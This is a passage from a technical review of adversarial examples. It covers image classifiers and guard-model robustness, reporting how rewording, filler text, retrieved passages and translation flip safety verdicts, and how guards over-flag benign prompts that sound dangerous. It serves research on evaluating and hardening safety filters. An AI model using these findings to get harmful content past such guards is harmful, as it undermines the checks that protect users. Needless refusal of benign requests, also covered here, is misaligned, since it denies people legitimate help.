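Random noise spreads over all directions, and only its component along u matters, but an attacker can put the whole change into u. Making the errors rarer helps surprisingly little. If the classifier erred on one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would be 0.48 away, only about twice as far.

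The boundaries of neural networks are curved, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Most test images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be smaller.

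The formula is less accurate for single images, where it gives the right scale but not a reliable distance. A classifier labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda image with noise at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. For a CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159.

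A related result holds for decision boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error is largest, and equals this bound, when the errors fill a half-space. The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to an error.

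The five classifiers that Ford and colleagues compared with this bound were already close to it. Such a classifier can move its errors much farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. This fits what they found for adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong and train it on them. On CIFAR-10, this training made small changes less effective, primarily because it lowered the error rate in noise. One exception was an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small changes better without doing better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

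Reducing a classifier's errors on noisy images is difficult. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on noisy images reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but 77.5% on test images with the same noise. Resistance to noise can also depend on how the images are stored. One ImageNet classifier trained with noise was 57% accurate on strongly noisy images when the researchers added the noise directly in memory, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had chosen the compression to fool the classifier.

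### Concentration of measure

Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, however good the classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies in or very close to any set that contains at least half of it. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, nearly all of the surface lies near the equator, so nearly every point is close to the opposite hemisphere.

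Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, reviewed these theorems and checked whether their assumptions hold for photographs. One theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, treats images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. It assumes that the density of each class, meaning how much probability the class packs into a given volume, never exceeds some number U, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or within distance ε of an image with a different verdict, with probability at least

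1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and for ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. In 150,528 dimensions, a change of length 1 alters each number by only about 0.0026. The theorem also covers perfect classifiers. Other theorems cover any classifier that makes some errors, if the distribution of inputs is concentrated enough.

Photographs of one class, such as pizza, don't fill the cube evenly. If a class occupies a volume of e^(−λn), U must be at least e^(λn), because all of the probability has to fit into that volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated λ by fitting a box around the images of each class. For thirty kinds of food at 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ was 2.27. The guarantee is then meaningful only if the mean squared change per number is above roughly λ/π, or 0.72, when the largest possible value is 1.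 Real attacks typically need a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001. For changes that small, the formula gives a probability below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

The estimate of λ may be inaccurate because some datasets had only a few hundred original photographs per class, and the researchers added rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies until each class had at least 30,000 images. A box around such copies may be smaller than the region the class occupies. But λ would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the guarantee to hold, and it grew with resolution in all three datasets.

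A classifier can be robust only if a class is confined to a tiny volume. The classes must also lie far enough apart, which is hard to check for photographs. The theorems therefore don't settle whether adversarial examples can be avoided for real images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 classifiers across three datasets, four designs and four treatments (no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training). As resolution rose, attacks succeeded with a smaller mean squared change to the image. Forcing a particular wrong label required only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and the gap narrowed at higher resolutions.

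Part of this trend follows from the unit of measurement. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so a change of the same length has a mean squared size 39 times smaller in the largest. The half-space formula also predicts this, since its distance doesn't depend on n. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

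### Useful but fragile features

The half-space formula relates one kind of error to another, but it doesn't explain why a classifier is sensitive to the direction u. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such directions often carry real information about the label. Classifiers use any pattern that helps them predict, including patterns that people can't see or would consider meaningless.

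"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines robust and non-robust features for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary changes each image, within set limits, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

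A feature can be both highly useful and fragile. Suppose that images have 10,000 grey pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in class +1 and 0.01 darker in class −1, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the average over all pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001, so it typically lies ten standard deviations on the correct side of mid-grey. Darkening every pixel of a +1 image by 0.02, a fifth of a pixel's standard deviation, makes the average equally strong evidence for −1.

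To find out whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and chose a wrong target class for most of its training images. They searched for a small change to each image that made the classifier assign it to the target class, then relabelled the changed image with that class. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

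One version used target classes chosen at random. Another used a fixed rule that labeled every dog "cat", for example. The table gives the accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

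Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The fixed rule provides better evidence because under it the visible content of the pictures suggests the wrong class. A classifier that had learned to call anything that looks like a dog a "cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new classifier reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something in the tiny alterations that also occurs in ordinary cats.

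Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using an adversarially trained classifier to build a new version of each training image that kept only the features this classifier relied on. A new classifier trained on these images by ordinary methods had good accuracy both on normal test images and under attack. When they used an ordinary classifier to build the images instead, the newly trained classifier was accurate on normal images but had almost no resistance to attack. Only the training data differed, so adversarial examples can't be purely a product of the training method.

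Non-robust features could also explain transfer, in which an adversarial example found for one classifier often fools others. Classifiers trained on similar data would learn similar features. When the researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

### Objections and replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses published by the online journal Distill in August 2019, Goh (2019) pointed out that a search towards a random target can also leave faint traces of robust features in an image. He trained a simple linear classifier on ten features that he could prove to be robust. With the random targets, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, so robust features explain some of the result in that version. It reached 6.81%, which is below chance, with the fixed rule,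 and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a new classifier can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. He trained a classifier briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new classifier trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace interprets this to mean that the wrong labels carry information about the classifier that produced them, so the new classifier partly copies the old one. For instance, if a classifier labels a horse on grass as a frog, the label still connects green backgrounds with frogs.

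Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this copying of features is what they had proposed. A new classifier can get good results from copied features only if those features are useful on ordinary images. The reply is persuasive, but Wallace's result shows that a classifier can learn successfully from wrong labels even when the images haven't been adversarially altered.

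In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the correct answer. Under one of two standard limits on the size of the change, these examples fooled a new classifier 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the resulting classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time because it had learned the false rule instead. These adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of one classifier and contain little information about the classes.

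Nakkiran also showed how such accidents can arise. He generated pictures that were either nearly all black or nearly all white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9. But after a large network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its classification of almost all test pictures. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. Training a safety filter to fit mistaken labels exactly might have a similar effect, although this experiment doesn't show how large it would be.

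Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can be bugs in this sense, and said they had never meant to blame the dataset alone. They still claim that fixing such bugs won't remove the problem as long as classifiers use fragile features. The transfer of adversarial examples between models supports this claim. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay, notes that if adversarial examples came only from the quirks of one training run, it would be strange for other models to make the same mistakes.

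### The explanations in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples, and they proposed another one based on superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is normally small because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many features whose effects on a target feature add up. If 80 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the target feature rises by 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4. As in the half-space case, many changes that are individually too small to matter have a large combined effect because they all push in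 the same direction.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, which is storing more features than a network has dimensions, makes networks easier to attack. In toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In real image classifiers, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could describe the hidden states with a few active features. The second network described adversarially trained classifiers better, which suggests that they have less superposition. Adversarial images made by a many-step search activated 2.8 times as many features in the classifier's last stage as clean images did. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so these results don't establish how much of the vulnerability it causes.

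*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features because an attacker can flip them with small changes to the input and because they interfere more with other features.

Other recent work mostly refines the feature explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" of the kind Nakkiran found. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the explanation to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead a classifier on unaltered natural images, and identifies ordinary test images on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones. If this holds up, the same features can cause failures under both attack and ordinary distribution shift.

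### From images to text

The evidence for these claims varies in strength, and it weakens further when the input is text.

| Claim | Support for images | Support for text |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in Gaussian noise imply errors close to most noisy inputs | proved for every classifier | no direct meaning for tokens; holds for noise added to hidden states |
| The nearest error to a clean input lies about where the half-space formula puts it | measured, with exceptions | analogy |
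| High dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable | proved only for classes spread widely over the space | proved only for artificial distributions, such as strings of independent random tokens |
| Classifiers rely on useful but fragile features | measured by the relabelling experiment | analogy from these experiments; needs tests on text classifiers |

An attacker can change a pixel by 0.0006, but can only replace a token or leave it alone. Even so, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million variants with one token replaced and about 1.9 trillion with two. Most are gibberish, and an attacker can't approach the useful ones in ever smaller steps.

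Concentration of measure also applies to sequences of tokens. Suppose a text consists of L independent random tokens and a filter errs on a fraction μ of such texts. McDiarmid's inequality implies that the average number of token replacements needed to reach an error is at most √(L · ln(1/μ)/2). For L = 1,000 and μ = 1%, this bound is 48 replacements, or about 5% of the text. For L = 20 and the same μ, it is almost seven, or about a third of the text. Tokens in real text depend heavily on one another, so this theorem has much the same limitation as those about evenly spread images.

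Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that image research relies on a proximity assumption: a small change almost never alters the true class. Ford and colleagues assume the same of their noise. A deeper difficulty is that this assumption often fails for text, where adding one "not" can reverse the correct verdict. A filter that gave the same verdict to every text within a few edits of the original would be robust in the sense used for images, but it would misclassify some of those texts.

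Researchers can instead call two texts close if they mean the same thing. That restores the proximity assumption, but meaning has no agreed unit of distance, and a person or a model has to judge which rewordings preserve it. If a language model does the judging, its mistakes add error to the measurement.

The half-space formula applies most directly to activation probes. A linear probe with weights w, constant b and a threshold of 0.5 has a flat boundary, and a hidden state x lies at distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from it, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If someone adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states, the half-space formula is exact. But users choose words, so they can reach only hidden states that some text produces. A probe's error rate under artificial noise therefore doesn't determine how many words an attacker must change.

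The feature explanation depends less on distance. The definition of a non-robust feature requires only a set of allowed changes, which for text could be all rewordings that preserve the meaning. The word "hack" would then be a useful feature if it occurs mostly in harmful prompts, but a non-robust one because a user can replace it with a synonym. Anyone who reads the prompt can see this cue, unlike the faint patterns in images. Accuracy figures from CIFAR-10 can't show how heavily a guard model relies on such words, so that has to be tested separately.

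## Surface cues: how rewording and added text change a guard model's verdict

Researchers test whether a guard model relies on particular words by rewording a text, adding unrelated material or translating it, then checking whether the verdict changes. These edits should leave the text's harmfulness unchanged, and ordinary users make them without trying to get past a filter.

### Why verdict training rewards shortcuts

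Most guard models learn by predicting a single token, the verdict. The penalty for each training example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict. The penalty doesn't depend on how the model arrived at p, so learning any pattern that separates harmful examples from benign ones reduces it.

Suppose that 1,000 training prompts contain the phrase "credit card details", and 950 of them are harmful. A model that gives each verdict a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.69 on these prompts. A model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 95% whenever the phrase appears has an average penalty of 0.20, so relying on the phrase alone removes more than 70% of the penalty. Most of the remaining penalty comes from the 50 benign prompts. The model could reduce it by learning why each of them is benign, but they are few and may be benign for different reasons,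 so it could also just memorise them. Ilyas and colleagues would call the phrase a useful but non-robust feature.

### Benign prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a filter relies on dangerous-sounding words. It contains benign prompts with such words, like a question about how to kill a computer process, and harmful prompts with similar wording, so a filter that judges by the words alone can't classify both kinds correctly.

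Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, wrote two variants of an XSTest prompt containing the phrase "credit card details". One moved the phrase, and the other tested whether guard models take into account that the card's owner is fictional. They showed four guard models progressively more of each version, from left to right, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each stage. In guards that predict a verdict token, the phrase largely determined the result, and moving it could reverse the verdict.

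They then revealed the XSTest prompts in steps of 10% of their length. For the verdict-predicting guards, the probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a short fragment was added. A jump isn't necessarily a mistake, because a few words can make a prompt harmful, and a partial prompt is an unusual input. It causes a false positive only if the full prompt is benign and the later words don't bring the score back down. The verdicts on complete prompts are therefore better evidence.

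PHTest is a collection of automatically generated prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". Lek and colleagues used only the prompts labelled harmless, so every prompt a guard model flags is a false positive. The table compares false positive rates on PHTest with F1 on XSTest and mean F1 over six benchmarks of prompts and replies.

| Guard model | False positive rate on PHTest | F1 on XSTest | Mean F1, six benchmarks |
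|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 2.0% | 41.22 | 35.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 5.2% | 88.41 | 78.05 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6.8% | 83.42 | 75.80 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 19.8% | 90.82 | 82.75 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 23.0% | 94.55 | 84.83 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, strict mode) | 31.9% | 85.71 | 80.00 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 72.1% | 79.92 | 70.13 |

WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest but still flagged almost a quarter of the harmless PHTest prompts, so a good result on one set of dangerous-sounding prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The largest ShieldGemma model rarely raised a false alarm, but its low F1 shows that it missed many harmful texts. These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where few benign prompts sound this dangerous.

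Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to test chat models for needless refusals, which they call "exaggerated safety". Refusal training can teach the same shortcut, because many of the harmful requests it pairs with refusals share words. A chat model that has learned to refuse at the word "kill" will refuse the question about killing a computer process.

### Cue position and whole-text scoring

Lek and colleagues also placed the phrase that made a prompt harmful at its beginning, middle or end, and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several verdict-predicting guards lost much of their F1 score when the phrase came early in a long prompt. A user who states a request and then pastes in background material produces the same kind of prompt without meaning to hide anything.

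Words outside the text being judged can also influence the verdict. In one experiment, guards saw 250 safe replies, each paired with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and were told to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 20.8 for Llama Guard 3. It rose by 0.4 points for NemoGuard and not at all for ShieldGemma, both of which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies.

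Lek and colleagues' own guard, LLaDA-Guard, takes its training signal from the whole text. It uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to restore hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. To judge a text x, it hides some of the tokens and measures how well it can restore them, once given the label "unsafe" and once given the label "safe". The score is

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe),

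and the guard flags the text if s(x) is above zero. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the probability of "unsafe" σ(s(x)), with the same σ as in the formula for an activation probe. Suppose that "credit card details" adds 2 to the score, while the fictional owner's name and the rest of the prompt subtract 3. The total is −1, the probability of "unsafe" is 27%, and the prompt passes.

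LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1% of the harmless PHTest prompts. Its mean F1 of 84.91 was the highest in the comparison, but only just ahead of WildGuard's. When the same trained model predicted the verdict directly, its mean F1 over five benchmarks was about four points lower, but on XSTest the difference was only 0.2 points. Scoring the whole text therefore seems to help, but there is less evidence that it helps by reducing reliance on dangerous-sounding words. The comparison also doesn't show how well the model would predict verdicts if it were trained only for that. By default, LLaDA-Guard scores three random maskings under each of the two labels, while an ordinary guard typically needs a single pass.

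Another approach is to train the guard to compare a prompt's most plausible safe and unsafe interpretations before it decides, as Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) did in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their guard still did worse on unfamiliar data. The version trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 88.87 on test prompts from that dataset but 69.25 on ToxicChat, where a version trained on ToxicChat reached 83.69.

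### Verdicts on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos measured how rewording an assistant's reply affects a guard model's score, on a scale where 1 means safe. Their texts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to reword each text several times and then to discard rewordings that it classified as changing the meaning.

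The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one rewording moves the score across the 0.5 threshold. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for texts whose original score was at most 0.25 (confidently unsafe), at least 0.75 (confidently safe), and in between (ambiguous).

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% |
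| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% |

Between 36% and 75% of the texts that the guard first scored as confidently unsafe had a rewording that it called safe. The reverse happened for fewer than 1% of the texts it first scored as confidently safe.

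These rates are higher than the chance that a given rewording flips the verdict. If each of n rewordings flips it independently with probability q, the chance that at least one does, which is the label flip rate, is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 15 rewordings, a q of about 4.5% gives a label flip rate of 50%. Rewordings of the same text resemble each other, so they probably tend to flip the verdict together, which would make q higher for the same label flip rate. Label flip rates are comparable only if the sets contain similar numbers of rewordings.

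The unsafe band probably contained few texts. Pinneri and Louizos give percentages without counts, but 35.71% matches 5 in 14, 38.9% matches 7 in 18 and 53.12% matches 17 in 32. If 5 in 14 is the actual count, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, and the ranking of the six models is unreliable. The safe band must have been much larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 texts.

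This imbalance could explain part of the contrast between the bands. If most texts score safe and the score varies with the wording, some of the few texts in the unsafe band are there because their original wording happened to score low. Other wordings of those texts will tend to score closer to the rest. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with the original score as the measure. The label flip rate also includes flips whether or not the first verdict was correct, so the figures don't mean that rewording a truly harmful reply gets it past the guard half the time.

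Some of the flips may also be correct. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge of meaning on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the standard for near-equivalence. Keeping only its most confident acceptances raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the true equivalents. In one of their examples, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The two sentences arguably differ in meaning, and the second is a familiar insult.

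Two sets of handwritten paraphrases avoid this problem because people checked that they were equivalent. The paraphrases in one set decline to answer a user, and those in the other agree with the user. Llama Guard 3 (8B) gave every refusal a mean score of at least 0.95 across the prompts that refusal was attached to. But for at least one prompt, its scores for "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" and the standard refusal differed by 0.98, almost the full width of the scale. Wording alone can therefore change a verdict completely, although the high means suggest that it rarely does for this guard and these sentences.

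### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the six guards to give all rewordings of a text the same score. For a set with scores p₁, …, pₙ, they computed a common target t and minimised the average distance from it,

(|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|)/n.

This needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. For the same reason, a guard that is wrong about most wordings of a text can become consistently wrong about it.

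Using the mean score as the training target made the guards more lenient. Suppose five rewordings score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.98. Three are below 0.5 and count as unsafe, but the mean is 0.57, so the target for all five counts as safe. After training on means, some guards gave no text a confidently unsafe score. Their verdicts flipped less often, but mostly because they called nearly everything safe, and they became slightly less accurate on BeaverTails, a benchmark of replies labelled by people. The median, 0.40 here, depends less on extreme scores, but training on medians also reduced accuracy.

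Pinneri and Louizos instead chose the target based on the skew of the scores, which they measured after converting each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)). If a few wordings score much higher than the rest, the target is low, such as the 25th percentile. In the example, this sets the target for all five wordings at 0.30, which counts as unsafe. If a few wordings score much lower than the rest, the target is high, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile.

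With this target, the average label flip rate over the three bands and six guards fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards and fell slightly for the smaller Granite Guardian. For Llama Guard 3 (8B), for example, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

The average exaggerates the improvement because it weights the three bands equally, although nearly all texts are in the safe one. The flip rate within a band can also fall without any change in the verdicts. Temperature scaling divides ln(p/(1 − p)) by a constant. If the constant is above 1, scores move towards 0.5 but never cross it, so the verdicts stay the same. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves the text from the unsafe band to the ambiguous one. For the 9B version of ShieldGemma, temperature scaling reduced the flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50% to 3.2%.

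Dividing the texts only at the threshold avoids this problem. The table gives the label flip rates before and after consistency training.

| Guard model | First scored unsafe: before | after | First scored safe: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 59.09% | 50.00% | 0.54% | 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 79.49% | 36.78% | 1.29% | 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 79.66% | 65.35% | 1.48% | 2.33% |
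| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 67.44% | 46.84% | 4.28% | 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 59.38% | 35.71% | 1.09% | 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 63.64% | 33.80% | 0.84% | 3.56% |

After the training, the flip rate fell in all six guards for texts scored unsafe, but rose in five of them for texts scored safe. For the smaller ShieldGemma, the increase would mean about 40 more texts with a flip among 1,500 scored safe. If only a few dozen texts scored unsafe, the total number of texts with a flip probably rose for that guard. The training was still useful because it made the guards less likely to change their verdict on a text they had flagged.

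Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, styles absent from the training paraphrases. These caused many more flips among confidently safe texts, between 6% and 49% before training. Training made the guards more consistent on the kind of rewording it used, but only partly on these new styles. The flip rate for confidently unsafe texts fell in all six guards. For confidently safe texts, it fell in three guards and rose in the other three, from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

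### Adding retrieved documents

A guard's verdict can also change when the request stays the same. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question before a language model answers it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how this longer input affects a guard model's verdict.

Researchers paired each of 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks with the five English Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest for it. Three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, judged every query with and without the passages. The researchers instructed the OpenAI models to act as guards. In a second test, the five guards judged 54,179 replies that eight language models had written to the queries. They judged each reply twice, once after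 the plain query and once after the query with its passages.

The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on queries and 8.4% of verdicts on replies, averaged over the five guards. These figures compare two versions of each input, so unlike Pinneri and Louizos's label flip rate, they don't grow with the number of versions tried. The rate for queries ranged from 3% to 24%, and Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. On replies, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so a guard's stability on one task is a poor guide to its stability on the other.

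On average, 72% of the verdict changes on harmful queries went from correct to wrong, and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested 1,569 benign queries from XSTest and a similar benchmark. About 14% of those verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes made the verdict wrong. The passages tended to move verdicts towards "safe", which corrected false alarms on benign queries but made the guards miss more harmful ones. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a long context makes them uncertain.

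The replies had no correct labels, so the researchers checked by hand 150 of the changed verdicts on replies to harmful queries. They judged that 64% of those changes made the verdict worse.

Adding a single passage caused many of the verdict changes, and increasing the number to ten usually caused few more. For Llama Guard 4, however, the share of changes that were for the worse rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Random passages caused somewhat fewer changes than relevant ones in most of the reply tests, but they caused more for Llama Guard 4 in the query tests. A different search method lowered the rates, but changes still occurred.

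Two simple fixes had little effect. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced verdict changes by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on replies. But with that instruction, a larger share of the query changes were for the worse in four of the five guards.

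### Different languages and dialects

Translation changes almost every word of a request but largely preserves its meaning. *MrGuard* (2025) describes XSafety as a parallel dataset, meaning that it contains equivalent prompts in several languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 caught 70% of the harmful XSafety prompts in English, 24% in Chinese, 20% in French, 18% in German, 14% in Arabic, 13% in Hindi and 11% in Japanese. A general shortage of data can't fully explain these gaps, because German and French text is plentiful.

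The English test set may differ from the others. The reported F1 and recall imply that 80% of the prompts flagged in English were flagged correctly, compared with 100% in the six other languages. This suggests that only the English version included benign prompts. If the harmful prompts differ too, part of the gap between English and the other languages comes from the test sets.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more carefully. They started from scenarios set in particular African countries and had a language model write two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario. They machine-translated the prompts into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, depending on the country, and annotators checked the translations and corrected them where necessary. Because safe and unsafe prompts share a scenario, the topic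 alone doesn't reveal the label.

Nearly half of the guard models had an average F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score about 50% if half the prompts were unsafe. Models that were better at recognising unsafe intent often had larger gaps between English and the African languages. This is partly expected, because a guard that is close to guessing in English has little accuracy to lose.

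Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error in eleven languages. They used hate-speech tests that native speakers had written or validated in each language, so the sentences differ but test the same abilities. The harmful cases express hate without slurs or profanity. The harmless ones resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they quote it to object to it. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3Guard (8B), with the label "controversial" counted as safe. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of their accuracy on harmful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones.

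| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUROC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The guard could barely tell harmful cases from harmless ones in Hindi written in Latin script, and it missed more than three quarters of the hate. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because an AUROC of 0.54 is close to guessing. This form of Hindi also had the lowest false positive rate, so a report that gave only false positives would make its speakers look the best served.

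Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6B to 8B parameters raised its AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi, while its mean AUROC in the nine other languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. PolyGuard, another guard model, had the same AUROC as the larger Qwen3Guard in Arabic and Hindi, although its training data included both languages. These guards were built to judge requests to a language model, not to detect hate speech, so the absolute error rates may overstate how badly they do in normal use.

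For dialects, the best evidence comes from older toxicity classifiers. A review by Sabadin and colleagues cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The labels in widely used training datasets already contained this bias. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its probable dialect. A guard model trained on such labels could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm. Testing it on a random share of the same data wouldn't reveal the problem, because its false alarms would match the faulty labels.

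## Long inputs: how an activation probe pools its evidence

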